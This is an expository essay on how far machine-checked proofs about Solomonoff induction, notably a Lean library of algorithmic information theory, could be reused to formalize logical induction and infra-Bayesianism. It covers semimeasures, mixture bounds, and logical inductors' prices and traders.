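# How much of formalized universal induction carries over to logical induction and infra-Bayesianism

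## The three theories and the claim of shared groundwork

Universal induction, also known as Solomonoff induction, is a mathematical theory of prediction. It describes an ideal rule for forecasting a sequence of zeros and ones when nothing is known about the source. In the long run, the rule does almost as well as any computer program could. Ray Solomonoff published the idea in 1964, and Leonid Levin made it rigorous around 1970. No computer can run the rule exactly, so it is used as a standard. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that universal induction solves the problem of formalizing optimal inductive inference.

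Logical induction and infra-Bayesianism are later theories that deal with matters universal induction leaves out. Logical induction gives probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Infra-Bayesianism is about learning in a world too complicated for any of the learner's hypotheses to be exactly right. People who work on idealized reasoning often treat universal induction as groundwork for theories like these. Many of its proofs have now been machine-checked, so if it is groundwork, someone who sets out to machine-check either later theory should find part of the job already done, though how much depends on details that the general description leaves out.

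### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Rothgang's lecture slides, *Introduction to Mathlib* (2026), describe the routine in Lean. The user imports the definitions and theorems the proof will need, writes a statement, and proves it with the help of tactics (small programs that fill in steps). Lean's kernel, a deliberately small piece of software, does the final check. According to the Lean reference manual, every tactic has to produce a complete proof term and the kernel only checks such terms, so a faulty tactic cannot get a false theorem accepted. As a further safeguard, other programmers have written their own checkers. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* runs them on all of Mathlib, Lean's main shared library, which is 112 million lines long in exported form. The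 fastest checker accepts all of it in 63 seconds.

Lean lets authors leave a gap in a proof with the keyword "sorry", so a careful project reports what its proofs rest on. *An Accuracy-Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information* (2026) includes a typical report in its appendix, which states that the proofs use only the three standard axioms of Lean and Mathlib and that no "sorry" remains. The same appendix has an example of something no machine can check. The paper's formal definition of mutual information returns 0 when the underlying divergence is infinite. This definition is legitimate but misleading, so the paper also proves that the infinite case never occurs in its theorems. Rothgang warns that a referee who receives a paper with certified proofs still has to review the definitions.

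A library consists mostly of definitions and lemmas. A definition introduces a named object. A lemma, or a theorem (Lean treats the two alike), is a statement about such objects with a checked proof. Another project can import the file and cite the lemma without proving it again, but only if the lemma's statement covers the project's own objects. A lemma about strings of zeros and ones does not apply to strings over a three-letter alphabet, even if the same proof would work word for word, until someone restates it for arbitrary alphabets and has Lean check it again. Mathematicians can write "the same argument shows" in a paper, but making that change in Lean sometimes takes five minutes and sometimes a month.

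Mathlib's contributors try to do this work in advance by preferring general definitions and weak hypotheses. In August 2026, Rothgang counted 285,000 theorems, 135,000 definitions and 770 contributors. Mathlib's maintainers don't accept everything, though. *Sequencelib* (2026) began as an offer to contribute some results about Sylvester's sequence, a textbook exercise, to Mathlib, whose maintainers advised a separate library. Specialized projects therefore tend to be separate libraries that import Mathlib. One is *Formalization of Algorithmic Information Theory in Lean 4*, whose documentation presents it as a base for a much larger formalization of the same subject and does not mention theories of agents.

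### Strings, semimeasures and the universal mixture

A predictor, in the set-up that Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, uses, takes the finite string x of bits seen so far and returns a probability for the next bit. One way to specify a predictor is to assign a number μ(x) to every finite string, meaning the probability that the whole sequence begins with x. For a probability measure these numbers satisfy

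μ(ε) = 1 and μ(x0) + μ(x1) = μ(x),

where ε is the empty string. The probability that a 1 comes next is then the ratio μ(x1)/μ(x). A fair coin, for instance, has μ(x) = 2⁻ⁿ for every string of length n.

Now take a list of measures μ₁, μ₂, … and give each a positive weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to at most 1. Their mixture is

ξ(x) = w₁μ₁(x) + w₂μ₂(x) + …

No term in the sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any single term:

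ξ(x) ≥ wᵢμᵢ(x) for every string x.

This property is called domination. One predictor dominates another if it gives every string at least a fixed positive fraction of the other's probability. The proof that the mixture dominates each μᵢ takes one line. Suppose a predictor incurs a penalty of −log₂ p whenever it gives probability p to the bit that then occurs. The penalties along x add up to −log₂ μ(x), so by domination the mixture's total exceeds that of μᵢ by at most −log₂ wᵢ for any string of any length. A predictor with weight 1/1024 can therefore beat the mixture by at most ten bits in total. Sterkenburg also derives a convergence theorem from a 1962 result by Blackwell and Dubins: if one of the measures on the list generates the data, then with probability 1 the mixture's predictions approach the true ones. Neither the penalty bound nor the convergence theorem involves computers.

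The natural choice for the list is every measure that some program can compute. There are only countably many programs, so the mixture exists, but no program computes it. The reason goes back to Hilary Putnam's 1963 argument against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. Given any computable predictor p, a program can build a sequence by repeatedly running p on the bits so far and adding a bit to which p gives probability at most 1/2. The resulting sequence is computable, but p never converges on it. A predictor that works for all computable measures therefore cannot be computable.

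The problem arises because no program can list exactly the predictors that always produce a prediction. A program may run well for a million bits and then hang, and no general procedure can tell in advance which programs will. If such a list could be generated, Putnam's recipe would use it to produce another predictor that always produces a prediction but isn't on the list. A program can, however, list all programs, including those that hang. Levin's framework includes them all and works with whatever they compute.

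What they compute is easiest to see on a machine that reads a stream of fair coin tosses and writes a stream of bits, never taking one back. Theorists call this a monotone machine. Let ν(x) be the chance that its output begins with x. Consider a machine that simply copies its input, except that after an initial 1 it runs some other program Q, and it resumes copying only if Q halts. Then ν(1) = 1/2. If Q runs for ever, nothing follows the 1, so ν(10) and ν(11) are both 0 and half of the total probability has gone missing. The numbers that come out of such machines are semimeasures, which satisfy only inequalities:

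ν(ε) ≤ 1 and ν(x0) + ν(x1) ≤ ν(x).

The semimeasure loss at x is the missing amount, ν(x) − ν(x0) − ν(x1). In the example, the loss is 1/2 at the string 1.

Semimeasures from machines are also lower semicomputable, which means a program can approximate their values from below, but with no computable bound on the remaining error. In the example, the approximation of ν(11) starts at 0 and moves up to 1/4 if Q halts. No general method can determine whether 0 is final while Q is still running, because such a method would solve the halting problem. The converse also holds. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026), which uses the same definitions, relies on a 2013 result by Wood and colleagues that monotone machines yield exactly the lower semicomputable semimeasures.

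A program can therefore list the whole class by listing the machines. The universal semimeasure is the mixture of everything on that list, with computable weights. It dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure by the inequality above, and it is also lower semicomputable, so it belongs to the class it dominates. No computable measure dominates every computable measure.

Sterkenburg calls the notion of a semimeasure "primarily a formal necessity" and doubts that it adds much. The universal semimeasure's predictions are ratios, and he proves that no program can approximate these ratios from below. A program can only produce guesses that eventually converge, and a later guess may be no better than an earlier one. He also points out that anyone willing to accept an uncomputable predictor could keep the plain mixture over computable measures and avoid semimeasures altogether. This helps in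 judging which parts of the theory can be reused. The mixture and the domination inequality are general facts about weighted sums. Missing probability and approximation from below are there only to get a universal element inside its own class, so a later theory that doesn't need such an element can do without them.

### Two later theories

Logical induction addresses uncertainty about mathematics. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. A person who hasn't computed the digit would sensibly give the claim a probability of one in ten, but probability theory does not allow this. If the claim is true, it follows from 1 + 1 = 2, and the axioms require a consequence to be at least as probable as whatever it follows from. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. In the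 paper's framework, a deductive process supplies a larger finite set of proved sentences each day, and the reasoner has to assign good probabilities to sentences well before they are proved. The central object is the logical inductor, a computable sequence of prices for sentences that no efficiently computable trader can exploit, where a trader is a strategy for buying and selling shares in sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues constructed one and proved many properties of it, including that its beliefs become consistent in the limit and reflect statistical patterns among sentences too hard to settle.

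Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for cases where the true environment lies outside the learner's hypothesis class. A Bayesian learner has good guarantees if its prior gives some probability to the truth. But a learner cannot hold a hypothesis that takes more computation than it has, and the real world, which contains the learner, takes more. Brittany Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes a betting game in which a Bayesian learner loses money. Omega, a very good predictor of people, has two yes-no questions, each with even odds, and offers a bet on one of them that pays $1.10 for a right answer and costs $1 for a wrong one. Bob, a Bayesian who assumes that his answer has no influence on the truth, sees a favorable bet and takes it. But he would get both questions right only a quarter of the time, and otherwise Omega can pick one that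 he gets wrong, so he loses 47.5 cents a round on average. Ingrid, the infra-Bayesian, holds a credal set, which is a closed convex set of distributions, here covering the ways Omega might choose. She values each action by its worst expected payoff over the set, which is negative for betting and zero for refusing, so she refuses. The theory's central object is the infradistribution. According to nLab's *infra-Bayesianism*, infradistributions generalize credal sets, which generalize probability distributions. An infradistribution replaces the distributions in a credal set with a-measures, each a finite measure plus a constant.

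### The claim and the case against it

Garrabrant and colleagues view their algorithm as "a Solomonoff-style approach to the problem of reasoning under logical uncertainty". Their list of what a good reasoner should achieve includes dominating the universal semimeasure, given enough time to think.

Cole Wyeth makes a broader case for AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, which predicts the results of its actions by a version of universal induction and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. In the sequence *AIXI Agent foundations*, Wyeth proposes the theory of AIXI as a central paradigm for agent foundations, the field that looks for mathematical accounts of idealized agents. Wyeth wants complaints about AIXI's limits to become theorems within the theory, and wants the limits repaired there too where possible. *responses to all criticisms of aixi* argues partly that AIXI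 can help researchers coordinate, because most people in the field know it at least slightly. Wyeth worries about a proliferation of approaches that share no tools. The announcement of AIXI Labs, a safety organization that Wyeth helped to start, is more guarded. It takes the provisional "modest stance" that AIXI is the minimal model rich enough to capture the problem of aligning a superintelligence.

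The boldest comparison is an older one by Rathmanner and Hutter. In a table that sets induction beside deduction, they place Solomonoff's probability opposite Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the axioms in which one can formulate all of mathematics. In its strongest form, the claim is that later theories of reasoning can state their definitions in terms of universal induction and cite its theorems, much as ordinary mathematics does with sets. None of these works is about machine-checked proofs, and a researcher can adopt AIXI as a paradigm without believing the strong claim. But a machine-checked library of universal induction saves work on later theories only if something like that claim holds.

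Critics reply that later theories replace the central objects. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor (Appel's pen name) and Vanessa use AIXI as their example of the setting they want to leave, where some hypothesis describes the environment perfectly. Running Solomonoff induction requires a halting oracle, a device that decides which programs halt, but none of the hypotheses it considers contains such a device. They replace probability distributions with infradistributions and Markov kernels (rules that assign a distribution over outcomes to each input) with infrakernels, and they revise updating and Bayes' theorem to match. The new objects include the old ones as special cases, but a proof library that has checked a theorem only for the old objects still needs a proof of the general version, which would then cover the special case too.

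Abram Demski argues that Solomonoff induction is an unrealistic model of bounded reasoning because it does not account for logical uncertainty. Wyeth thinks this is probably true, but *responses to all criticisms of aixi* argues that AIXI remains valuable as a limit point for bounded reasoners, and that logical induction, though interesting, may not last. In 2016 Open Philanthropy published material on the research of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where logical induction was developed. According to that material, even very general formalisms like AIXI "aren't applicable" when a reasoner reasons about itself.

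Wyeth also concedes that the major approaches to agent foundations build their own mathematical tools that are not based on AIXI, with the possible exception of the learning-theoretic agenda, the research program from which infra-Bayesianism came. That exception may be weak evidence, since Wyeth admits in the same post to not understanding infra-Bayesianism. In *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, Wyeth adds that researchers in the field often cite AIXI as a negative example.

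Much of this is a dispute about what people ought to study. Wyeth makes his recommendation because shared tools are lacking, so their absence can hardly refute it. The sentence in *Logical Induction* is about inspiration. Garrabrant and colleagues designed their algorithm to meet just two of their requirements, computability and resistance to exploitation, and then proved that ten others follow, including domination of the universal semimeasure. The universal semimeasure is therefore a benchmark the inductor beats, which is a weaker connection than being part of the inductor. Neither Wyeth's recommendation nor the sentence about inspiration settles which lemmas a later proof would cite.

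### Five levels of reuse and the deletion test

"Builds on" covers very different relations between two bodies of proof, and it helps to grade them.

| Level | What carries over | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct import | The later project cites a definition or lemma exactly as it stands | A theorem that some reasoner dominates the universal semimeasure needs the definition of the universal semimeasure |
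| Import after generalizing | The lemma is too narrow, and someone restates and rechecks it before citing it | The domination inequality, proved for binary strings, restated for weighted sums of any non-negative functions |
| Shared general library | Both projects cite a third library and neither cites the other | Both take infinite sums and integrals from Mathlib |
| Same proof idea | A person who knows one proof writes the other faster, but no checked text carries over | Giving every predictor on a list some weight, and giving every trader on a list some weight |
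| Same word only | Nothing | "Loss" as missing probability, and "loss" as an agent's penalty for acting badly |

The levels can overlap. A lemma general enough to serve two theories may end up in Mathlib, which moves it from import after generalizing to the shared general library. The fourth level matters because a known proof idea can save a mathematician weeks, but the saving comes from having read the argument, which a textbook would provide just as well as a machine-checked file.

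A project can import much more than it uses, so its imports do not settle the level. In *The Network Structure of Mathlib*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2026) mapped 308,129 declarations and the links between them, and found that developers use a median of 1.6% of what they import. The companion *Technical Report* explains that this figure counts each direct import separately. The share would be even smaller if it also counted everything those imports bring in. A logical induction library could therefore import all of universal induction and use almost none of it.

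A better test is to suppose that the universal-induction library were deleted while Mathlib stayed, and ask what someone formalizing the later theory would have to rewrite. They would have to rewrite whatever they had imported directly, and any lemma they had generalized that still depended on the deleted files. The other three levels would require no rewriting, because Mathlib would still be there, a proof that merely follows an old idea is already complete in its own file, and no proof depends on a shared word. The test works just as well for a library that nobody has written yet, because one can go through the published definitions and theorems and ask which of them would cite the missing files.

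It also shows how much a later theory depends on the library, which matters more than whether it depends on it at all. An experienced Lean user could re-prove the domination inequality in a few minutes, since the proof is that a sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as each of them. Replacing the proof that a program can list all lower semicomputable semimeasures would be far more work, because the new proof has to deal with actual programs, encodings and approximations step by step. A later theory that needs only the inequality therefore depends very little on the library, even if its papers mention Solomonoff often.

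## What has been machine-checked about universal induction

Formal work on universal induction began with the closely related idea of Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. Similarly, the complexity K(P) of a predictor, represented by a computable measure P, is the length of the shortest program that computes P. The universal mixture usually gives P a weight of about 2^(−K(P)), so simpler measures count for more.

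Catt and Norrish (2021), in *On the Formalisation of Kolmogorov Complexity*, checked some of the basic theorems in the HOL4 proof assistant. These include the invariance theorem (switching to another universal programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant) and the theorem that no program can compute K. They also proved the Kraft inequality: if no program in a set is the beginning of another, the sum of 2^(−length) over the set is at most 1. This guarantees that the weights above have a finite sum. The eventual goal was to formalize AIXI, as Catt wrote in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2022), but Solomonoff's distribution and all theorems about agents remained future work. Some of the results were also weaker than one would like. For instance, the bound on the complexity of a pair (x, y) has an error term of twice the length of y. Since the complexity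 of y is at most about its length, the error can be larger than the complexity of y.

In Coq (now called Rocq), Lauermann's *A Formalization of Kolmogorov Complexity in Synthetic Computability Theory* treats every function from numbers to numbers as computable, which removes the need for a model of computation. *Synthetic Kolmogorov Complexity in Coq* (Forster, Kunze and Lauermann, 2022) assumes that a universal function exists, because building one from a concrete machine model adds a lot of work. Treating every function as computable would be hard to combine with Mathlib, whose logic allows definitions of functions that no program computes, including the universal semimeasure. In *Exploring randomness computably*, Trucchi, Kirst and Forster plan to extend the Rocq work to random infinite sequences.

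### Alexey Milovanov's library

Alexey Milovanov, who also does research on Kolmogorov complexity, wrote the Lean library. It grew quickly. The first announcement, *Foundations of Kolmogorov complexity* (February 2026), covered less than the HOL4 project had: the invariance theorem, a few inequalities, the uncomputability of K, and a counting proof that some strings have no description shorter than themselves (there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits and only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter programs).

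All of that concerned plain complexity, where any string may serve as a program. Universal induction needs prefix complexity, where no valid program is the beginning of another, because the Kraft inequality then applies. By June the library had prefix complexity, lower semicomputable semimeasures, mixtures and domination lemmas. But the June description, *Formalization of Algorithmic Information Theory in Lean 4*, included a disclaimer that readers should not expect a finished textbook theory with exact coding-theorem equalities. The coding theorem states that the prefix complexity K(x) and −log₂ m(x) differ by at most a constant, where m is a universal semimeasure on single strings rather than growing sequences. This was a serious gap because the theorem is the main result connecting short programs with high probability.

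The November description, *Formalized Algorithmic Information Theory in Lean 4*, has no such disclaimer. It lists Solomonoff induction, a variant for predicting only selected bits, and a group of theorems about predicting infinite sequences. The library covers only "selected results" from its main reference, a book by Shen, Uspensky and Vereshchagin, and a table records which of the book's items are covered and which are missing. An audit script searches the code for "sorry" and checks which axioms the proofs use.

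*Complete bipartite embeddings, lattice non-embeddability, and non-Euclidean powers of information distance* (Hou, 2026) uses a chain rule from the library that splits the complexity of a pair into the complexities of its parts, with only a constant error. The usual proof of that rule uses the coding theorem, so the coding theorem gap had probably closed by September. The rule is also a sharp version of the HOL4 result with the oversized error term.

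### The mixture lemma and the ten-bit bound

The lemma most likely to be useful in later theories is the domination inequality, which is much easier than any of the above. It states that a mixture ξ = w₁ν₁ + w₂ν₂ + … satisfies ξ(x) ≥ wᵢνᵢ(x), and it holds for any non-negative weights and any functions νᵢ with non-negative values.

A full proof has to deal with the infinite sum. For fixed x and i, and any n ≥ i, the finite sum w₁ν₁(x) + … + wₙνₙ(x) is at least wᵢνᵢ(x), because it contains that term and no negative ones. The infinite sum is the least upper bound of these finite sums, so it is also at least wᵢνᵢ(x). The proof doesn't use the structure of x, so x could be any kind of object.

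The bound on log loss carries over from measures to semimeasures with one extra term. Suppose that the weights add up to at most 1 and that the component of interest has wᵢ > 0 and νᵢ(ε) = 1. The predicted probabilities are ratios, which cancel along a string except at its two ends, so the total penalty is

L(ν, x) = log₂ ν(ε) − log₂ ν(x).

Subtracting the component's penalty from the mixture's gives

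L(ξ, x) − L(νᵢ, x) = log₂ ξ(ε) + log₂ (νᵢ(x)/ξ(x)) ≤ −log₂ wᵢ.

The term log₂ ξ(ε) is at most 0 because ξ(ε) is at most 1, and the other term is at most −log₂ wᵢ by the lemma. If νᵢ(x) = 0, the component's penalty is infinite and the bound holds trivially. The term log₂ ξ(ε) doesn't appear in Sterkenburg's proof for measures because weights that add up to 1 make it 0. A semimeasure may assign the empty string a value below 1, so a formal proof for semimeasures has to account for this term.

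Now take a weight of 2⁻¹⁰. Suppose one component is certain that every bit will be a 1, and the rest of the weight sits on a fair coin. If the data really are all 1s, the component never pays anything, while the mixture gives n ones the probability

ξ(1ⁿ) = 2⁻¹⁰ + (1 − 2⁻¹⁰) · 2⁻ⁿ.

The mixture at first predicts almost like the coin and loses nearly a full bit on the first 1. After ten 1s it has lost about 9.0 bits in total and gives the next 1 a probability of about 0.75. After twenty it has lost 9.9986 bits and gives the next 1 a probability above 0.999. The total loss approaches 10 bits but never reaches it, even if the sequence goes on for ever. The bound limits only the total, so in a less favourable case the mixture might predict well for a million steps and then lose most of its ten bits on a single bad prediction.

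In Solomonoff's own theorem, a computable measure P generates the data, and the squared differences between P's predictions and the universal predictor's have a finite expected total. Milovanov (2020), in *Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequences*, sketches the proof and notes how little it requires. Let M be the universal semimeasure, and let c be a constant with P ≤ cM. The first step turns M into a measure by giving any missing probability to one of the two possible next bits, which preserves the inequality. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of P from M on strings of length k (the expected value, under P, of log₂ P(x)/M(x)) is then at most log₂ c for every k. Each extra bit increases this divergence by the expected divergence between the two predictions for that bit. Pinsker's inequality bounds each squared error by (ln 2)/2 times the divergence for that bit, so the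 expected total is at most (ln 2)/2 · log₂ c. If P has weight 2⁻¹⁰ in M, then c can be 2¹⁰ and the bound is about 3.5.

Milovanov writes of the inequality P ≤ cM that "this is the only information we need about M". Programs become relevant only when someone wants a single M that satisfies such an inequality for every computable P.

| Step | Uses computability? | Main ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| ξ ≥ wᵢνᵢ | No | Sums of non-negative numbers |
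| A mixture of semimeasures is a semimeasure | No | The same sums, compared at x0, x1 and x |
| Excess log loss is at most −log₂ wᵢ | No | Cancelling ratios and the mixture lemma |
| Expected squared error has a finite total | No | Divergence and Pinsker's inequality |
| A program can list every lower semicomputable semimeasure | Yes | Universal machine |
| The mixture over that list is lower semicomputable | Yes | Approximation from below, term by term |
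| P can have a weight of about 2^(−K(P)) | Yes | Prefix complexity |

### Random sequences and errors in print

Computability matters much more when the goal is a guarantee for individual sequences. The expected-error theorem implies that the universal predictor converges to P with probability 1, but allows exceptions. Hutter and Muchnik showed that, for some universal semimeasures, the exceptions include a Martin-Löf random sequence, meaning one that passes every effective statistical test for P. In Milovanov's version of their example, P is a fair coin and the random sequence consists of the binary digits of a number α that a program can approximate from below. The uniform distribution, cut off above α, is a lower semicomputable semimeasure. It predicts every 0 in the sequence with certainty, whereas P gives each a probability of 1/2. If the universal mixture gives this component enough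 weight, the mixture's predictions never converge to P's on this sequence.

Milovanov's remedy is to choose one measure at a time. After seeing x, the predictor picks a computable measure Q that minimizes

3K(Q) − log₂ Q(x),

which favors measures that are simple and fit the data well, and then predicts whatever Q predicts. This converges on every Martin-Löf random sequence. The price is a much worse bound on the expected total of squared errors, of order K(P) · 2^(1.5K(P)) where Solomonoff's is of order K(P). The proof needs a universal semimeasure in earnest. To compare two measures P and Q, it forms a third whose next-bit probabilities are the averages of theirs. The third measure is computable, so M dominates it as well, and from this Milovanov derives that P and Q make similar predictions on any sequence that is random for both. A mixture over some arbitrary list would not do, since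 the averaged measure might not be on the list.

The library contains checked proofs of these theorems as Milovanov published them in a 2024 journal article. It also contains his counterexample to Lemma 5 of his own published proof, a claim that was supposed to hold uniformly over measures. The convergence theorem and the finite error totals still hold, and the library contains corrected polynomial bounds for certain classes of measures closed under finite mixtures.

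Other people's papers had problems too. *Point-to-set principles in dynamical systems* (Dinowitz, 2026) expresses quantities such as the dimension of a set in terms of the Kolmogorov complexity of its points relative to an oracle. Some of its printed claims are false, and the library contains counterexamples to them and proofs of a corrected version. A 2014 proof by Cai, Downey and colleagues also appears to have a gap in one lemma. Milovanov changed the construction at that point and proved the theorem, but has not confirmed the gap with them.

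None of these errors affects the mixture lemma or the bounds that follow from it, but they do matter when choosing between importing a proof and imitating one. A mathematician who reuses a proof idea from a journal also copies its mistakes, at least until Lean rejects a step, and finding the mistake can take longer than the rest of the proof. Importing a checked file removes that risk for the theorem as stated.

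### What another project can import

Hou's paper shows that outsiders can use the library. It studies information distance, which measures how long a program has to be to turn one string into another. Hou proved that strings can reproduce the distances in any finite complete bipartite graph, up to scale and a bounded error, and that no set of strings can do the same for the whole integer line. The formal version takes the definition of conditional prefix complexity directly from Milovanov, along with the existence of an optimal machine, the chain rule, the existence of Martin-Löf random sequences, and the Levin–Schnorr theorem, which characterizes those sequences by the complexity of their initial segments. Hou's own code supplies the matrix construction, the coding bounds and the arguments against embeddings. Without the library, Hou would have to rewrite most of the standard theory of prefix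 complexity. Heavy reuse is to be expected, though, because Hou's theorems are about Kolmogorov complexity. How much a theory with a different subject could reuse depends mostly on how Milovanov set up the definitions.

The library represents programs as partial functions, which may have no value at some inputs, for example because the program runs forever. Milovanov took this notion from Mathlib, so any other Lean project that uses Mathlib's definition of computability can connect to the library without translating between machine models. This basic layer is therefore not specific to universal induction. A theory whose algorithms must always give an answer, such as logical induction, would also need separate proofs that those algorithms halt.

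Finite objects are bitstrings. This suits universal induction, whose data are already bits, but other uses have to encode their objects. Hou represented strings differently internally and had to prove that the conversion preserves length and that the complexities agree. Field elements and matrices also needed fixed encodings. In logical induction, the objects would be sentences, rational prices and trading strategies. These are all finite, so the same approach would work with more labor. Infra-Bayesianism uses probability distributions on continuous spaces, and such distributions are not finite objects in general.

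Many of the probability results take values in the extended non-negative reals, the numbers from 0 to infinity inclusive. (Complexities can also be infinite, for strings that a given machine never outputs.) This is convenient for mixtures because every infinite sum of such numbers has a value, so the mixture lemma needs no assumption about convergence. With ordinary reals it would need one, because Lean's library, Mathlib, assigns the value 0 to a series that doesn't converge, and the sum could then be smaller than one of its terms. Mathlib already has the general fact that a sum of extended non-negative reals is at least as large as each term, so the mixture lemma adds very little worth importing. The disadvantage is that these numbers can't be negative, and subtraction stops at 0. A trader who has sold shares short has a negative holding, so formalizing a market requires ordinary reals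 and conversions between the two types.

The theorems about incompleteness concern what a formal system can prove about complexity. Milovanov lists the properties that a formal system must have and proves the theorems for any system that has them, without defining a particular system of arithmetic. Anyone with a concrete system can then obtain the theorems by checking that it has these properties. But the work does not include an actual theory, with axioms and a program that lists its consequences. Logical induction starts from such a program, its deductive process, so formalizing it would still require building the theory and the program.

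Resource-bounded machines were added later and may prove more useful for logical induction, because its traders must be efficiently computable. They are used in theorems about random strings. *Limit on the computational power of C-random strings* (Milovanov, 2026) proves that, for a suitable universal machine, no polynomial-time program can solve the halting problem, even if it can query whether a string is random. A string counts as random here if its plain complexity is at least its length. To formalize this theorem, Milovanov needed definitions of polynomial-time programs that can consult an oracle. In the paper's proof, these programs output whole numbers as well as yes or no, which is closer to what a trader does. But a trader outputs a trading strategy, so the definitions will probably need some adaptation.

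Most of the library's theorems leave a constant or a logarithmic term unspecified. This is normal for Kolmogorov complexity, where the constant depends on the programming language, but it prevents a later project from deriving a specific number from them, as it can derive "ten bits" from the mixture bound. A project also has to use the same version of Lean as the release it imports. According to Reservoir's *kolmogorov_complexity* (2026), an entry in the index of Lean packages, the library had three releases between September and mid-November, for Lean 4.33.1, 4.28 and 4.35. Hou avoided surprises by fixing the import to one particular state of the code.

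### AIXI

Nobody appears to have formalized AIXI in any proof assistant. Web and preprint searches in late 2026 found no such project, although Catt had named it as the goal in 2022. The closest work is Zhang's Lean library on reinforcement learning theory, presented in *RL Theory in Lean*. It includes results about linear temporal-difference learning, a practical method for estimating future reward, but no universal mixture.

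A project to formalize AIXI could start from Milovanov's library. The library's prediction theorems assume that the predictor doesn't affect the bits it sees, whereas AIXI's observations depend on its actions. Someone would have to restate the definition of a semimeasure so that each value is conditional on the actions taken so far, and redo the proof that a program can list all lower semicomputable such semimeasures. The mixture lemma would carry over directly. Rewards, expected values and the choice of the best action would have to be formalized from scratch.

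## The definitions of logical induction and its theorems about the universal semimeasure

The definition of a logical inductor, unlike that of AIXI, involves no mixture or semimeasure. Garrabrant and colleagues use semimeasures only later, in theorems about the limit of a logical inductor's prices.

### Prices, proofs and worlds

The definitions start from a language of propositional logic, in which "not", "and", "or" and "implies" combine atomic sentences into longer ones. First-order theories such as Peano arithmetic (PA), the usual axioms for the whole numbers, can be expressed in this language by treating every basic equation and every sentence that begins with "there exists" as an atomic sentence. For example, "1 + 1 = 2, and there is no largest prime" is built from two atomic sentences, "1 + 1 = 2" and "there exists a largest prime".

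A pricing is a computable function that gives every sentence a rational number from 0 to 1. A market is a computable sequence of pricings P₁, P₂, …, one for each day. On day n, a share in φ has the price Pₙ(φ). The share is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. Its price also serves as the reasoner's probability for φ.

The nearest object to a pricing in universal induction is a semimeasure, which also assigns numbers to finite objects. Both are described in terms of probabilities, but a semimeasure must satisfy ν(x0) + ν(x1) ≤ ν(x), while a pricing need not satisfy any such condition on a given day. A market may price both φ and "not φ" at 0.9 on the same day. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a market that, on day 17, prices "φ and ψ" at 0.12 and ψ alone at 0.01, which would make the probability of φ given ψ 1,200 percent. The inequality also would not make sense for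 sentences, because they do not form a tree as strings do. Of any two strings, either one extends the other or they are incompatible, but two sentences can overlap without either implying the other, and whether one implies the other may be an open problem.

A market as a whole is closer to the sequence of approximations a program uses to compute a semimeasure from below. Both are computable sequences of rational-valued functions, although the approximations can only rise and prices can move either way. The definition of a computable function comes from Mathlib in both cases, so what they share here is a general library.

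The evidence comes from a deductive process, a computable sequence D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ … of finite sets of sentences. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of PA that has a proof of at most n characters. Universal induction gets its data one bit at a time in a fixed order, while a deductive process can settle sentences in any order. The only notion the definition needs from computability theory is a program that lists a set, which again comes from the shared general library.

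A world assigns true or false to every sentence. It is propositionally consistent if it respects the connectives, so that "φ and ψ" is true exactly when φ and ψ both are. PC(Dₙ) is the set of propositionally consistent worlds in which every sentence of Dₙ is true. These are the worlds not yet ruled out on day n, and some of them are mathematically impossible. For example, the 87,653rd digit of π may be both a 7 and an 8 in one of them, because ruling that out takes arithmetic as well as the connectives.

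The worlds in logical induction match the sequences in universal induction more closely than the vocabulary suggests. The truth values of the atoms determine those of all other sentences, so once the atoms are numbered, a propositionally consistent world is an infinite sequence of bits. PC(Dₙ) then corresponds to the set of sequences compatible with the data so far. After the string 01, this set contains the sequences that begin with 01. After a proof of "φ or ψ", where φ and ψ are atoms, it contains the sequences in which at least one of two particular bits is 1, and no single string describes that set. Lemmas about sequences that extend a string would therefore count as "import after generalizing".

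### Traders and exploitation

A trader uses formulas in the prices to decide how many shares to buy. The permitted formulas, called expressible features, use the prices of particular sentences on particular days, rational numbers, addition, multiplication, the maximum of two numbers, and 1/max(1, x), a form of division that avoids dividing by zero. For example, max(0, P₆(φ) − P₇(ψ)) is 0.3 if φ cost 0.50 on day 6 and ψ cost 0.20 on day 7.

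The formulas are restricted so that they are all continuous in the prices. Without this restriction, a trader could exploit a sentence χ that is true exactly if its own price is below 50 cents. By buying χ below 50 cents and selling it at 50 cents or more, the trader would profit at every possible price. With a continuous strategy, any switch from buying to selling passes through a price at which the trader does neither, and the market can set that price. Universal induction has no counterpart to this restriction, because the semimeasures in a mixture do not depend on the mixture's predictions. A Lean project would have to define the formulas itself, but it could use Mathlib's general theory of continuous functions.

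A trading strategy for day n has the form

T = ξ₁·(φ₁ − Pₙ(φ₁)) + … + ξₖ·(φₖ − Pₙ(φₖ)),

where each ξᵢ is an expressible feature that uses prices up to day n. It gives the number of shares of φᵢ to buy, or to sell if it is negative. Each bracket is one share minus its current price, so every trade has value zero at the prices of the day. A trader is a sequence of strategies, one for each day, and it is efficiently computable if some program writes down the strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. Traders correspond to the components of a mixture, but only at the level of the same proof idea. A component never takes a negative value, while a trader can owe shares. And a lower semicomputable semimeasure may have values that no program can compute, whereas a trader has to finish its work in polynomial time.

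Suppose a trader buys one share of φ at 0.40. While φ is open, the holding is worth +0.60 in the open worlds where φ is true and −0.40 in the others. Once the deductive process has proved φ, the holding is worth +0.60 in every open world.

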